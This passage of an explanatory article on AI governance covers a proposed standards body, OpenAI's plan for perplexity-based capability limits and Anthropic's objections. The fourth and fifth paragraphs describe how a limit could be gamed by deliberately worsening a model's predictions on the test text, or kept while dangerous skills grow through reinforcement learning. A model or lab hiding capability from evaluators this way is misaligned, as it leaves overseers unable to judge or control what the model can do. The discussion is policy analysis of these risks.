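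The private body and the public agency could coexist. Thomas thinks that only legislation can create the full system, but that work could start without it. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organise industry for national security, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among the labs, which would be exempt from antitrust law. Federal departments could then refuse to buy models that failed the body's standards. A lab could still leave, but it would lose government contracts.

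### Limits on capability

OpenAI's newest proposal would limit how far AI may exceed human ability, whoever enforces the limits. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on a series of limits that would rise over time. Labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

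Perplexity is simple to calculate. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum, and a lab whose model fell below it would have to prove its safeguards before continuing. Unlike terms such as "state-of-the-art" or "adequate", a numerical limit leaves little room for argument, as long as everyone measures perplexity on the same text and in the same units.

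Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan objected four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Labs usually want their models to score well on benchmarks, but a limit gives them a reason to make a model look less capable than it is. A lab could do this by worsening the model's predictions on the test text while leaving its other skills intact.

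Kaplan also warned that the measure would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without improving its text prediction, so a lab could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. This objection seems the more serious one, because the lab would not have to cheat to stay within the limit. Kaplan still published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

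Even with a perfect measure of capability, the standards body would need the labs to let its assessors test models during training, including models that the labs might never sell. A lab could pass a capability limit months before release, and a body that sees only finished models would find out too late. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products is also the kind most likely to raise antitrust concerns in court.
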